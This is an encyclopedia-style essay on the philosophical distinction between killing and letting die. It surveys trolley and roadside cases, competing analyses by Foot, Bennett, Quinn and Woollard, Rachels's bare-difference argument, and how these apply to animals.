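# Killing and Letting Die: Trolley Cases, Life Support and the Moral Status of Animals

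## Killing, letting die and moral status: the terms and the standard cases

Someone who poisons a rival kills him, while someone who could pull a drowning stranger out of a river but walks on lets her die. Many people think killing is harder to justify than letting die, and moral philosophers disagree about whether they are right. The present debate goes back to an article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), and mostly concerns human victims. It is harder to say whether the distinction also holds for animals, partly because philosophers disagree about what people owe them.

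### The roadside cases

Suppose a driver is hurrying to save two people from drowning in a rising tide. On the way she passes an injured man who will die without help, but if she stops for him, the two will drown. In a second version, the man is unhurt but stuck on a narrow road, in no danger except from her car, and she can reach the two only by driving over him. In both versions, one person dies if she drives on and two die if she stops. Yet most people think she may drive past the injured man but may not drive over the trapped one.

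The pair comes from Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), which has a jeep and five people to save. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, use the smaller version with two to state a common-sense view that they reject. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes another variant, in which a mountain rescuer with two badly injured men aboard either leaves a third man in the path of a rolling boulder or pushes the boulder towards him to clear the way. The verdicts seem to stay the same across these versions, so they probably do not depend on details of the car or the road.

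A few philosophers deny that a rescuer must save the greater number. In a reply to Foot's 1967 article, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that someone who takes a boat to a single stranded person wrongs nobody in the larger group left behind. This view is compatible with the roadside pair, which requires only that the driver *may* leave the one.

The same cases can be described with three dogs in place of the three people. The dogs are strays, so no owner has a claim, and they are similar in age and health. Hardly anyone would object to leaving the injured dog in order to reach the other two. It is less clear whether driving over the trapped dog is permissible. Some philosophers expect the verdict to change when the victims are animals. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Shelly Kagan suspects that most people would accept killing one rabbit to save five,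 though he rejects the theory that would make sense of this.

Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, quote both remarks and present them alongside experimental results. In one study, participants rated infecting and killing ten healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred of the same species, on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 2.85 for humans and ranged from 4.33 (pandas) to 4.85 (pigs) for animals, with dogs in between. Participants therefore judged the human and animal cases differently, but on average they rated killing the dogs only slightly above neutral. Killing in the study saved ten lives for every one taken, so a driver who runs over one dog to reach two has a much weaker justification.

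There are at least two ways to explain why we might judge a case differently when it involves dogs instead of humans. Perhaps only the number of survivors matters in the dogs' case. Or perhaps there is a moral constraint against killing dogs, as there is against killing humans, but it is more easily overridden. We need some terms to distinguish these explanations.

### The terms

*Killing* is bringing about a death through one's own causal contribution, though philosophers dispute the exact analysis. *Letting die* is failing to prevent a death that one could have prevented and did not bring about. A bystander who has no rope and cannot swim does not let a drowning man die, because she could not have saved him. A poisoner who watches the poison take effect could perhaps have prevented the death, but he has not merely let his victim die, because he brought it about.

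Neither "killing" nor "letting die" implies blame. Persson and Savulescu point out that earthquakes and predators kill, although nobody holds them to moral standards. Killing is normally one way of doing harm, and letting die one way of allowing it, so the central principle in this debate is named for the broader distinction between doing and allowing harm.

The *doctrine of doing and allowing* is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing the same harm, other things being equal. Woollard (2021), in *'Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people' and the doing/allowing distinction*, distinguishes two kinds of justification. One is based on what the agent would lose by avoiding the harm. Ann will lose an arm if she is late to hospital. She may leave Victor to drown, but she may not push him into deadly water to get there in time. The other kind, which is also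 the one at issue in the roadside cases, is based on the greater good. Alice is driving five mortally wounded strangers to hospital, and she may likewise leave Victor to drown but may not push him in.

One could consistently hold that a person must give up more to avoid harming an animal, such as a zebra, than to rescue one, and also that she may kill one zebra to save two.

The opposing position is the *equivalence of killing and letting die*, the claim that the difference has no moral weight in itself. Rachels (2001), in *Killing and letting die*, puts it as the thesis that the two are equally bad. Someone who accepts equivalence can still think that most actual killings are worse than most actual lettings die because of other differences. For instance, killers tend to have worse motives, and refraining from killing is usually less burdensome than mounting a rescue.

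A *constraint* is a moral prohibition on harming one individual even when the harm would prevent more harm to others. If the driver may not run over the trapped man to save two, a constraint protects him. A *threshold* is the amount of good at which a constraint no longer forbids the harm. Most constraints plausibly have one. Woollard observes that almost nobody thinks doing harm is always impermissible, no matter how small the harm or how much would be lost by avoiding it.

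Killing people is more contentious. Foot leaves room for the view that nothing could justify torture or the deliberate killing of the innocent, and many people seem to hold a similar view. Kahane and Caviola asked participants how many humans a vaccine would have to save for killing ten people to be right, and 65% answered that no number would be enough. Only a minority gave that answer about killing animals.

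*Moral status* is a being's standing to be considered for its own sake, together with the strength and kind of protection this gives it. Smashing a neighbour's window wrongs only the neighbour, because the window has no moral status. Kittens do have moral status, since torturing a kitten is wrong mainly because it is bad for the kitten, as Woollard says. Their status may still differ from that of adult humans, and many people who would never keep a human as a pet see nothing wrong with keeping a contented cat. Theories of what gives animals their status differ widely, and some tie it to what an animal loses by dying.

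A *person*, in the philosophers' sense, is a being of any species with self-consciousness and related mental capacities. A newborn baby is human but not yet a person, while great apes and dolphins may be persons without being human, so comparing humans with animals is not always comparing persons with non-persons. Persson and Savulescu challenge the suggestion that the distinction between killing and letting die matters only out of respect for persons. They point out that common-sense morality treats killing a newborn as worse than letting one die. Woollard is inclined to extend the full protection that people have to every human child and adult, whatever their cognitive ability, though she offers no general argument for this.

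### A claim about justification

The doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act. It does not imply that every killing is worse than every letting die. That would be implausible, because killing an attacker in self-defence may be permissible and letting one's own children starve is appalling.

An unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad if they differ in no other respect. Quinn (1989), who defends the doctrine of doing and allowing in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, illustrates this with a comparison reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A householder has a right that the police not enter her home without permission, and a right that ordinary citizens not do so. The right against the police is easier to override, since officers may enter in some circumstances where a passer-by may not. Yet an unjustified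 break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a private citizen. How much blame a violation deserves is a separate question from how hard the right is to override. On Quinn's view, blame depends far more on motive and on the harm the agent expected.

Foot accepted in 1967 that allowing a death can be as bad as causing one. A man may murder his child by withholding food or by giving poison, and the law may convict him either way. Her later essay explains why such examples do not refute the doctrine. A parent has a strict duty to feed the child as well as a duty not to poison it, and there is no special reason to consider breaching one less serious than breaching the other. A good reason not to give aid, such as two people drowning further down the road, may excuse a failure to help without excusing a killing.

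### Four distinctions that are easily confused with it

The distinction between killing and letting die is most likely to be confused with a distinction about intention. A driver who fatally hits a pedestrian he never saw has killed her without intending to. An heir who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. The doctrine of double effect, a separate principle, gives weight to whether an agent intends a harm or only foresees it. A philosopher can accept that doctrine without giving weight to the difference between killing and letting die, or the reverse.

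Refraining from killing is usually, but not always, easier than saving a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts throwing a life preserver, which takes a moment, with the case of a driver whose light vehicle has lost its brakes. She has to strain to hold on to a tree so that the vehicle doesn't roll into a pedestrian and kill them.

The word "allow" also makes it easy to confuse killing with making a death certain. Some believers say that God only allowed a murder, meaning that God made it possible without guaranteeing it. The distinction between certainty and probability may well matter morally, but it is separate from the distinction between doing and allowing. If a poisoner gives small doses that leave the victim a 20% chance of survival, and the victim dies, the poisoner has still killed him. And if only one person can water a plant and she neglects it, she guarantees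 its death but still lets it die.

Finally, people tend to call a death a killing because they think somebody acted wrongly. The standard example is a mother who does not feed her baby, whom many would say killed it. Persson and Savulescu think that she let the baby die, which was monstrous, and that calling this a killing is a moral judgement in the form of a description. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people's moral appraisal of behaviour generally affects whether they class it as doing or allowing. If "killing" simply meant "wrongly causing or permitting a death", the doctrine would be true by definition and not worth discussing. Most philosophers therefore look for an account of the distinction with no moral content, though Thomson, for one, doubted that the difference is wholly non-moral.

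### Action and inaction

It is hard to explain the difference between killing and letting die as the difference between acting and doing nothing, because a person can let someone die while acting. In both roadside cases the driver keeps her foot on the accelerator, so she is acting even when she lets the injured man die.

Some omissions seem to count as doing harm, and some actions seem only to allow it. Foot mentions an actor who fails to turn up for a performance and so spoils the play, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. In Jonathan Bennett's example of allowing by action, a benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. On the most natural reading, she has let the child die. Foot also remarks that a respirator that somebody had to switch on each morning would pose the same moral problems as one that runs until somebody switches it off,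 although an omission would end the patient's life in the first case and an act in the second.

Not everyone accepts these descriptions. Quinn states the doctrine in terms of harmful action and harmful inaction, and philosophers who side with him have to explain the benefactor's telephone call differently. Theories of how to draw the distinction differ most sharply on cases of this sort.

### What turns on the doctrine

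Euthanasia is the application that people are most likely to face in ordinary life. *Active euthanasia* is causing a death for the sake of the one who dies, and *passive euthanasia* is letting that individual die for the same reason. If the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself, it gives no reason to object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible. Accepting the doctrine may not give a reason to object either, because the doctrine is about harm, and death arguably does not harm a patient whose remaining life would be nothing but suffering. Someone could therefore accept the doctrine and still see no reason to prefer a slow death to a lethal injection. Many pet owners reason in roughly this way about a dying dog, though some of them would hesitate to do so about a parent.

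Famine relief raises the question on a larger scale. Most people in rich countries let strangers die when a donation could have saved them. Foot thinks it extremely implausible that buying a winter coat with money one might have sent to Oxfam is as bad as murdering someone for the price of the coat. Rachels grants that people who do not give blood or sign a donor card do not feel like accessories to murder.

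Anyone who denies the doctrine has to revise one of these attitudes. According to Woollard, morality would have to be either much more permissive than people suppose, allowing them to kill to protect their own projects, or much more demanding, requiring constant sacrifice to save others. Including wild animals would make the second option even more demanding, since starvation, disease and predators threaten millions of them at any time.

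The doctrine also bears on whether one may kill some to save more. Foot compares a doctor who withholds a scarce drug from one patient, because the same dose would save five others, with a doctor who cuts up one patient for spare parts to save five. Almost everyone accepts the first doctor's conduct and recoils from the second's. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, generally deny that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it, so they have to explain the difference in another way, such as by the fear that such a hospital would cause. Bombing civilians to shorten a war and reduce the total number of deaths is a more realistic instance of the same problem. The trolley cases are another instance, but they present a problem for the doctrine because many people think it permissible in those cases to kill one person to save five.

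McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, gives a reason to be uneasy even about the roadside verdict. If the driver stops, two people die instead of one, and all the good in a life she could have saved is lost. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than that.

The same reasoning applies to the dogs, and many people seem ready to accept it there. Someone who would drive over one dog to reach two, but would not drive over one man to reach two, cannot defend the difference just by saying that dogs matter less than people. If they do, the dog on the road and the two dogs further along all matter less in the same proportion, so the balance between them is unchanged. She needs a reason why the prohibition on killing, in particular, should be weaker for dogs or not apply to them at all.

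## What makes a death a killing

Whether the prohibition on killing protects dogs or only people, applying it requires knowing which deaths are killings. Causation alone doesn't seem to separate killing from letting die, because both seem to make a causal difference to whether somebody dies. When a houseplant dies because its owner failed to water it, most current theories of causation treat that failure as a cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. On the simplest of these theories, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, and the plant would have lived if its owner had watered it. The problem is to explain how killing and letting die contribute to a death in different ways.

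### Would the death have happened without the agent?

One approach is to imagine the situation without the agent, the person whose conduct is in question. If the victim would still have died, the agent only let him die. Otherwise, the agent killed him. This works well in ordinary cases. A man held under water by a murderer would have lived if the murderer had not been there, while a man who drowns as an indifferent bystander looks on would have drowned anyway.

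If we test for killing by imagining the agent away, the results depend on how we do it. Shelly Kagan considers whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. In his example, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and his brother starves. If the king had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat, so on this test the king killed him, though he clearly just let him die. Kagan uses such cases to discredit the whole distinction between killing and letting die.

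In another of Kagan's cases, a king saves his queen from choking and stabs her in the thigh at the same moment. She is better off than she would be if he did not exist, but he has still harmed her. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, concludes that a test should concern the particular harm, here the wound, and not the victim's overall welfare.

Perhaps we should ask only whether the death would still have happened if the agent had been absent. Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, objects with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. On this test Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Nor does having Hans in reserve make Franz's conduct any less wrong.

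Alan Donagan's version imagines the agent present but inert, as if asleep or in a trance. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention* (1993), restates it as two conditions. A person allows an outcome if she could have behaved so that it did not happen, and if it would have happened had she not exercised her agency at all. This gives the right answer about the starving brother, who would have died even if the king had fallen into a trance.

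Donagan's test does less well with Howard-Snyder's example of a man who wakes on a hillside to find a rock rolling towards him. He could jump aside, but he sees that it would then kill some children further down, so he tenses his muscles and lets it hit him. Howard-Snyder thinks he obviously stops the rock. On Donagan's test he only allows it to stop, because his body would have stopped it too if he had stayed asleep. Bennett adds a case in which someone feels a spasm coming on that will shove a parked vehicle towards a cliff. He could suppress it but chooses not to. On Donagan's test this is a case of allowing, and Bennett suspects that few people will be comfortable with that.

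Under another test Kagan considers, an agent kills if the harm would not have happened had he reacted differently. This test would count every letting die as a killing. For example, if an onlooker watches Maude drown, she would not have drowned had he pulled her out.

### Most of the ways the agent could have moved

Bennett's own test looks for the weakest fact about a person's conduct that, added to the facts about the surroundings, completes a causal explanation of the outcome. It doesn't require us to imagine the agent away. In his case *Push*, somebody pushes a vehicle without brakes down a slope and over a cliff, and the explanation needs the fact that he pushed it. In *Stayback*, the vehicle is already rolling, and somebody who could put a rock in its path does not. He may have been making a daisy chain at the time, but the explanation needs only the fact that he didn't put the rock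 there. For Bennett, a person makes something happen if the fact needed is positive, as in *Push*, and allows it to happen if the fact is negative, as in *Stayback*.

He defines a negative fact by the proportion of the agent's possible movements that would have led to the outcome, because almost any fact can be worded with or without "not". He pictures a square in which each point is a completely specific way the agent could have moved at that moment, including keeping still. A line divides the movements that would have led to the outcome from those that would not. The agent allowed the outcome if nearly all the movements would have led to it, and made it happen if only a tiny proportion would have. If neither region is much larger than the other, the test gives no answer.

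Both regions usually contain infinitely many points, so Bennett measures them by how specific the descriptions of the movements are. In *Stayback*, perhaps a few dozen kinds of push or kick would get the rock into the vehicle's path. Each has many near-copies, such as the same kick aimed slightly wide, that would leave the vehicle rolling. The region in which the vehicle survives is therefore very small.

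The test applies to any victim. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because most of the things she could have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug from the path of a car lets it die, because most of the things she could have done would also have left it there.

Warren Quinn produced two cases in which Bennett's test seems to give the wrong answers. In one, if Henry keeps perfectly still, metallic dust will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will disturb the dust and save Bill. In the other, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. On Bennett's test, Henry kills Bill by sitting still in the dust but merely lets him die by waving an arm in front of the detector. Most people would say the reverse. Quinn adds that Henry may sit still in the dust if he must do so to save five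 others, but may not set off the detector to save five.

Bennett stands by his verdict about the dust. In real life, he suggests, keeping still is almost always one of many things a person could do that would lead to the same outcome, so people assume too quickly that someone who keeps still is allowing it. He also imagines Henry sweating and straining to stay motionless because he wants the explosion. This may feel more like making the explosion happen, but Bennett concedes that the example gets some of its force from Donagan's test, since Henry's body would have moved if he had not exercised his agency. He concludes that both tests capture part of the ordinary distinction, and that people are confident only when the two agree.

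A person can clearly kill by keeping still. Howard-Snyder imagines a woman who ends up sitting on a child's chest because of a mild earthquake. If she stays there until the child dies, it is plausible that she has killed the child. But this doesn't settle the matter in Bennett's favour. Howard-Snyder also imagines a camper who lets a raccoon eat his food by deciding not to ring a nearby bell that would scare it off. If he is so closely surrounded by bells that any movement would ring one, he still seems only to let the raccoon eat, although nearly everything he could do would save the food. The woman's weight presses on the child, whereas neither Henry nor the camper acts on anything.

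Howard-Snyder's best-known objection to Bennett's test concerns an assassin called Sassan, who is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save Victor by turning his gun on Baxter, but he shoots Victor, who dies instantly. Because almost anything else Sassan could have done would also have ended with Victor dead, Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely let Victor die, even though he shot him.

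Bennett replied to Howard-Snyder that the relevant outcome is Victor's dying at that time or earlier. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have led to a later death, so he did bring about the earlier one. Howard-Snyder answers by moving Baxter closer or giving him a faster gun, so that his bullet would kill Victor at exactly the same instant. Sassan still kills Victor, and Bennett's reply no longer helps.

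Donagan's test fails here too, because Baxter would have fired if Sassan had gone into a trance. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard traces the trouble to these tests' shared assumption that the agent's conduct makes the difference to whether the harm occurs. If a bulletproof shield protects Baxter, Victor will die whatever Sassan does, but Sassan still kills Victor if he shoots him.

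The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describe a repair that Woollard later proposed. The test becomes how many of Sassan's possible movements would have left the relevant fact about his behaviour in place, rather than how many would have left Victor dead. Very few would have made it true that he pulled the trigger, so he counts as doing harm. The repair seems right about Sassan, but it works only if we can already tell which fact about his behaviour is relevant.

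### Harmful sequences

Foot starts from what actually happened instead of what would have happened. A coroner's verdict tells us what someone died of, and in most cases we can pick out a particular fatal sequence and ask how the agent was related to it. Foot recognises four possibilities:

- *Initiating* a sequence is setting it going, for example by putting poison in a drink.
- *Sustaining* it is keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
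- *Forbearing to prevent* it is not stepping in to stop a sequence that is already under way.
- *Enabling* it is removing an obstacle that was holding it back.

A person does harm by starting or sustaining a fatal sequence of events, and allows harm by enabling the sequence or refraining from preventing it. A driver who passes an injured man at the roadside refrains from preventing his death, while a driver who runs over a trapped man starts a new fatal sequence.

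Sustaining should be listed separately because people can do harm through a process they did not start. In Woollard's example, a heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, and Jones reaches through a hole and pushes it into the branch where somebody is trapped. He did not set the rock rolling, but he surely kills the person. Foot's explanation, in a footnote to a 1985 article, is that someone who sustains a sequence initiates a new stage of it.

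Sassan's case is no longer a problem, because the sequence that killed Victor ran from Sassan's finger on the trigger to the bullet wound, and Sassan started it. Baxter's shot belongs to a sequence that never took place. Foot sets aside some cases in which nobody can pick out a single fatal sequence. Lawyers discuss one such case, in which a man travels into the desert with two enemies, one of whom bores a hole in his water barrel while the other fills it with brine.

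Quinn objects to Foot's account with the case of a man who has always lit his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel, though he never promised to. One day he has to rush off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man lets his neighbour die, but it is hard to say which existing sequence he failed to prevent, because the neighbour was not freezing, or in danger in any familiar sense, before he left.

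Samuel Rickless replies that there was a sequence, consisting of the worsening weather, the neighbour's vulnerability to cold and his inability to light the furnace himself. Woollard agrees, and adds that what matters is whether the agent's conduct is part of the sequence or only a condition for its continuing, not whether the sequence began before the conduct. It is harder to explain why the man's failure to light the furnace isn't part of the sequence, along with the cold. Quinn points out that Foot could stipulate that failures to help never are, but she would then be relying on the idea of inaction, which her account was supposed to do without. The account also gives no rule for telling sustaining from enabling. Woollard considers it promising but incomplete.

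### The most direct contribution

Quinn treats inaction as the basic notion. On his view, an agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. The driver who passes the injured man is acting, but her driving explains his death only by explaining why she did not stop to help, so her most direct contribution is an inaction. When she runs over the trapped man, her most direct contribution is an action. Sassan's is pulling the trigger, whether or not Baxter is present.

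Quinn allows one exception. A woman riding a train to save some people from drowning sees a man tied to the track ahead. She can stop the train but chooses not to, because she wants to reach the others. Quinn thinks she kills the man although she does nothing, because the train acts as her agent, carrying her where she wants to go and crushing him on the way. He thinks she would not have killed the man if she had left the train running for some other reason and would not have minded somebody else stopping it.

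This makes the difference between killing and letting die depend on what the passenger wants. Howard-Snyder, criticising a different account, insists that we should be able to tell doing from allowing without knowing the agent's state of mind. The objection also seems to apply to the train case, because the passenger is equally still in both versions and the same train runs over the same man.

A more basic complaint is that Quinn never explains what an action is. He says that allowed harm occurs because the agent did not perform some kind of action. Bennett asks why *not pushing the vehicle* isn't a kind of action. If it were, the vehicle in *Push* would crash because the agent failed to perform it, and he would merely have allowed the crash. Quinn would reject this, but Bennett thinks Quinn could explain why only with some account of negative facts.

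Woollard suggests that the counterfactual tests could supply what is missing if applied to the agent's behaviour rather than to the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. Suppose instead that he stands by while Baxter fires. If Sassan had never existed, it would still be true that he did not shoot Baxter, so his contribution is an inaction.

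### Chains of substantial facts

Woollard returns to Foot for her own theory and tries to say what makes something part of a sequence. One possible answer is a physical connection. Howard-Snyder proposed that in typical cases of doing harm, physical forces run from the agent to the victim, as they do from the woman to the child beneath her. But Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns the trigger works by removing a catch that holds back a spring. The gunman only removes an obstacle and supplies none of the energy that drives the bullet, but still kills the victim rather than merely letting them die.

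In her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard uses the term *substantial facts* for facts about some change or addition to the world. As Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, all positive facts are substantial, but a negative fact is substantial only if it is contrary to our normal presuppositions, the background assumptions we take for granted. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. If the chain contains a non-substantial fact, her behaviour is only a condition for the harmful sequence, and she allows the harm.

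In *Push*, the chain of facts runs through the push, the rolling and the fall, which are all positive. In *Stayback*, the chain depends on the negative and unsurprising fact that no rock is in the way. Foot's absent actor does harm by an omission because everyone takes his presence for granted. A murderer who sucks the oxygen out of a room also does harm, because people normally presuppose that a room contains air.

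Woollard makes one exception. The absence of a barrier counts as *relatively substantial* if the barrier belongs to the victim, if a third party who owns it has authorised its use to protect him, or if he has some claim to it that does not rest on need. Someone who kicks away the victim's own rock therefore kills him, while someone who kicks away a rock that belongs to nobody only lets him die. This gives Foot a way to separate sustaining from enabling, but it makes the boundary of killing depend partly on property.

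A beaver's dam keeps the water around its lodge deep enough to deter predators. If someone breaks the dam and predators then eat the beavers, whether that person killed them or only let them die may depend on whether an animal can have a claim to a dam. This question does not arise under Bennett's test or Quinn's.

Blair doubts that normal presuppositions can settle whether a death is a killing. He imagines a war zone where bombs that use up the oxygen in the air have been falling for years. Nobody there would find a lack of oxygen surprising, so on that account a soldier who suffocates people with such a bomb would merely allow their deaths. The freezing neighbour may pose the opposite problem. His helper had always come to light the furnace, so the helper's absence seems as unexpected as the actor's, yet we want to say that the helper let the neighbour die.

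In another of Blair's cases, somebody pushes an occupied car down a slope, and the rolling car triggers a landslide that sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car. The pusher has clearly killed the occupant, but the death depends on the absence of the rock. Woollard replied that the push does not contribute *only* through that absence, because the death would still have depended on the push if somebody else had moved the rock. Blair answers with an ordinary stabbing. The victim dies because blood stops flowing through his heart, and if the loss of blood flow had not depended on the stabbing, his death would not have either. Here the killer seems to contribute only through an absence. Woollard could say that people normally take a beating heart for granted, but this raises the problem of the war zone again, since stabbings are common in some places.

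### Four cases compared

The table applies each test, in its original form, to two ordinary cases and two of the troublesome ones. Donagan's version represents the counterfactual tests.

| Analysis | Holding a head under water | Not throwing a lifebelt | Staying still while dust closes a circuit | Shooting while a backup assassin waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donagan | Killing | Letting die | Letting die if relaxed; killing if staying still takes an effort | Letting die |
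| Bennett | Killing | Letting die | Killing | Letting die |
| Foot | Killing | Letting die | Letting die | Killing |
| Quinn | Killing | Letting die | Letting die | Killing |
| Woollard | Killing | Letting die | Letting die | Killing |

The accounts of Foot, Quinn and Woollard match most people's verdicts in all four cases, but each relies on an idea that is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Woollard's verdict about the dust, for example, depends on the assumption that we don't normally take for granted that a man alone in a room will fidget. Someone new to the debate could apply Bennett's and Donagan's tests, but those tests give the wrong verdict about Sassan. Howard-Snyder suspects that "doing and allowing" covers several largely overlapping distinctions rather than one. That would explain why the analyses agree much more about drowning than about dust. It would also mean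 that anyone who thinks killing is worse has to say which distinction matters.

### Letting oneself kill

Some cases are hard to classify even when the cause of death is clear. Nathan Hanna describes an agent who put poison in a teapot this morning. One person drinks from it at the same time every afternoon, and the agent can still warn him. If she keeps quiet and he dies, she has killed him by poisoning the teapot. But her silence does not seem to be a second killing. As Hanna puts it, she fails to prevent her past behaviour from constituting killing.

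Her silence isn't an ordinary letting die either. Suppose she can either warn the tea drinker or save five strangers from drowning. Someone choosing between letting one person die and letting five die should normally save the five, but Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn her victim. Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain path. If keeping quiet were killing, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should kill the one. Yet it seems that she may not drive over him.

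The first verdict applies less clearly to animals. A farmer who put out poisoned bait last night sees a stray dog approaching it, and can either call the dog away or save five other strays from a flood. Some people would probably tell him to save the five. If they are right, people's special responsibility for deaths they have set in motion is weaker when the victim is a dog.

Foot's account shows why the poisoner is hard to classify. Foot distinguishes starting a fatal sequence from allowing one to continue that we did not start. This afternoon the poisoner is allowing a sequence to continue, but she started it.

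Ingmar Persson raises a similar problem about a woman with her finger on a trigger who feels a spasm coming on. Unless she suppresses it, the gun will go off and kill Vic. Persson thinks it best to say that she lets herself kill him. He argues that defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing must give special importance either to what an agent does now or to the difference between her own agency and everything outside it. He finds it mysterious why the present moment should matter so much, and somewhat self-indulgent to care more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. Hanna's verdicts seem to require both. They imply that the poisoner has a special reason to stop her past act from killing, but not one strong enough to justify killing someone else now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna argues that explanations of why the poisoner's silence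 is worse than merely letting die tend to imply that it is as bad as killing, and that explanations of why it is less bad than killing tend to imply that it is no worse than letting die.

Charlotte Unruh argues that the structure of the teapot and spasm cases is common, however contrived the cases themselves may seem. She finds it wherever people can still prevent harm from their earlier conduct, as when they decide whether to limit the climate change that their past carbon dioxide emissions will cause.

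## Whether killing is worse than letting die in itself

Holding a child's head under water is clearly killing, and watching him drown is clearly letting him die, even though cases involving spasms and poisoned teapots are hard to classify. Clear cases can test the doctrine of doing and allowing even if philosophers never agree on what makes a death a killing. The American philosopher James Rachels gave the best-known argument that uses such cases.

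### The bathtub cases

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) describes two men who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the boy and makes it look like an accident. Jones sneaks in with the same plan, but as he enters, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but the boy drowns without his help.

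The argument has three steps:

1. The cases differ only in that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his cousin die.
2. Jones behaves just as badly as Smith.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself.

To support the verdict on Jones, Rachels imagines him pleading that he only stood and watched. If letting die were less bad in itself, this plea should count in his favor, but it doesn't seem to. Rachels infers that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons, though Rachels thinks the injection is often kinder.

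Philosophers call this a bare-difference argument. Perrett's *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) defends the general argument that if a case of killing and a case of letting die are alike in every other morally relevant way, and neither is morally worse, then the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

### Whether the cases match

Scott Hill argued in 2018 that Jones can either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith cannot merely let his cousin die, because his cousin is in no danger. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin face down in the water, as Jones does, but insists on killing him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hill judges this man's behaviour worse than either Smith's or Jones's, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. On this explanation, the third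 man could have got his inheritance in a less bad way, by letting his cousin die, but chose not to. If killing and letting die were equivalent, letting his cousin die would have been just as bad.

Perhaps the third man seems worse only because he wants so much to do the killing himself. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, replies that we would then have to explain why this preference is bad. A murderer's insistence on wearing a green T-shirt rather than a red one does not make his crime any worse. Hill concludes that a preference for killing is worse because killing is worse. This doesn't follow, because people with a taste for killing are dangerous. They will kill when no convenient accident is available, and that is a reason to think badly of the third man even if what he did was no worse than what Jones did.

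Zak Kopeikin, who defends Rachels, tries to remove the difference in preferences. In his version, each man finds his cousin unconscious in the water, does not care how the boy dies, and tosses a coin. Smith's coin lands heads, so he gently holds the boy down, while Jones's lands tails, so he watches him drown. The two men do seem equally bad here.

Hill shares this impression but does not trust it. He compares two drunk drivers who mount the same kerb in the same way, one of whom happens to hit a family. We think that driver has done something worse until someone stresses that only luck separates the two. Stressing luck makes different acts look alike, so the coin would make killing and letting die look equivalent even if they were not. Hill thinks the same is true of the original bathtub cases, in which Jones's cousin slips by chance.

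This reply works against consequentialists, including many of Rachels's allies, because they already accept that the driver who killed a family did something worse. It works less well against someone who thinks that luck cannot make an act more wrong, because she can say that the coin corrects our judgement instead of distorting it.

Kopeikin also objects that Hill's third man is more violent than Jones. Hill therefore imagines a killer who is about to release a painless gas when he notices that an accidental leak will kill his cousin anyway. The killer patches the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill still finds this at least a bit worse than leaving the leak alone, but this verdict is much less striking than the original.

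Frances Kamm doubts that even Smith and Jones are on a par. She thinks that if killing the man were the only way to bring the child back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. Some people will not share this judgement. Those who do can still consider the men equally wicked, since how wicked someone is and how much he must give up to repair the harm are separate questions.

### From one pair to every pair

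Even if the bathtub cases match perfectly and the two men are equally bad, it may not follow that killing and letting die are equivalent in general. Shelly Kagan points out that the inference relies on the unstated assumption that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every matched pair. He traces this assumption to the idea that each feature of an act contributes a separate amount of good or bad, and the act's moral status is the sum. Kagan asks why the features should combine by addition and not by multiplication or in some other way. Many things are not the sum of their parts, and *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

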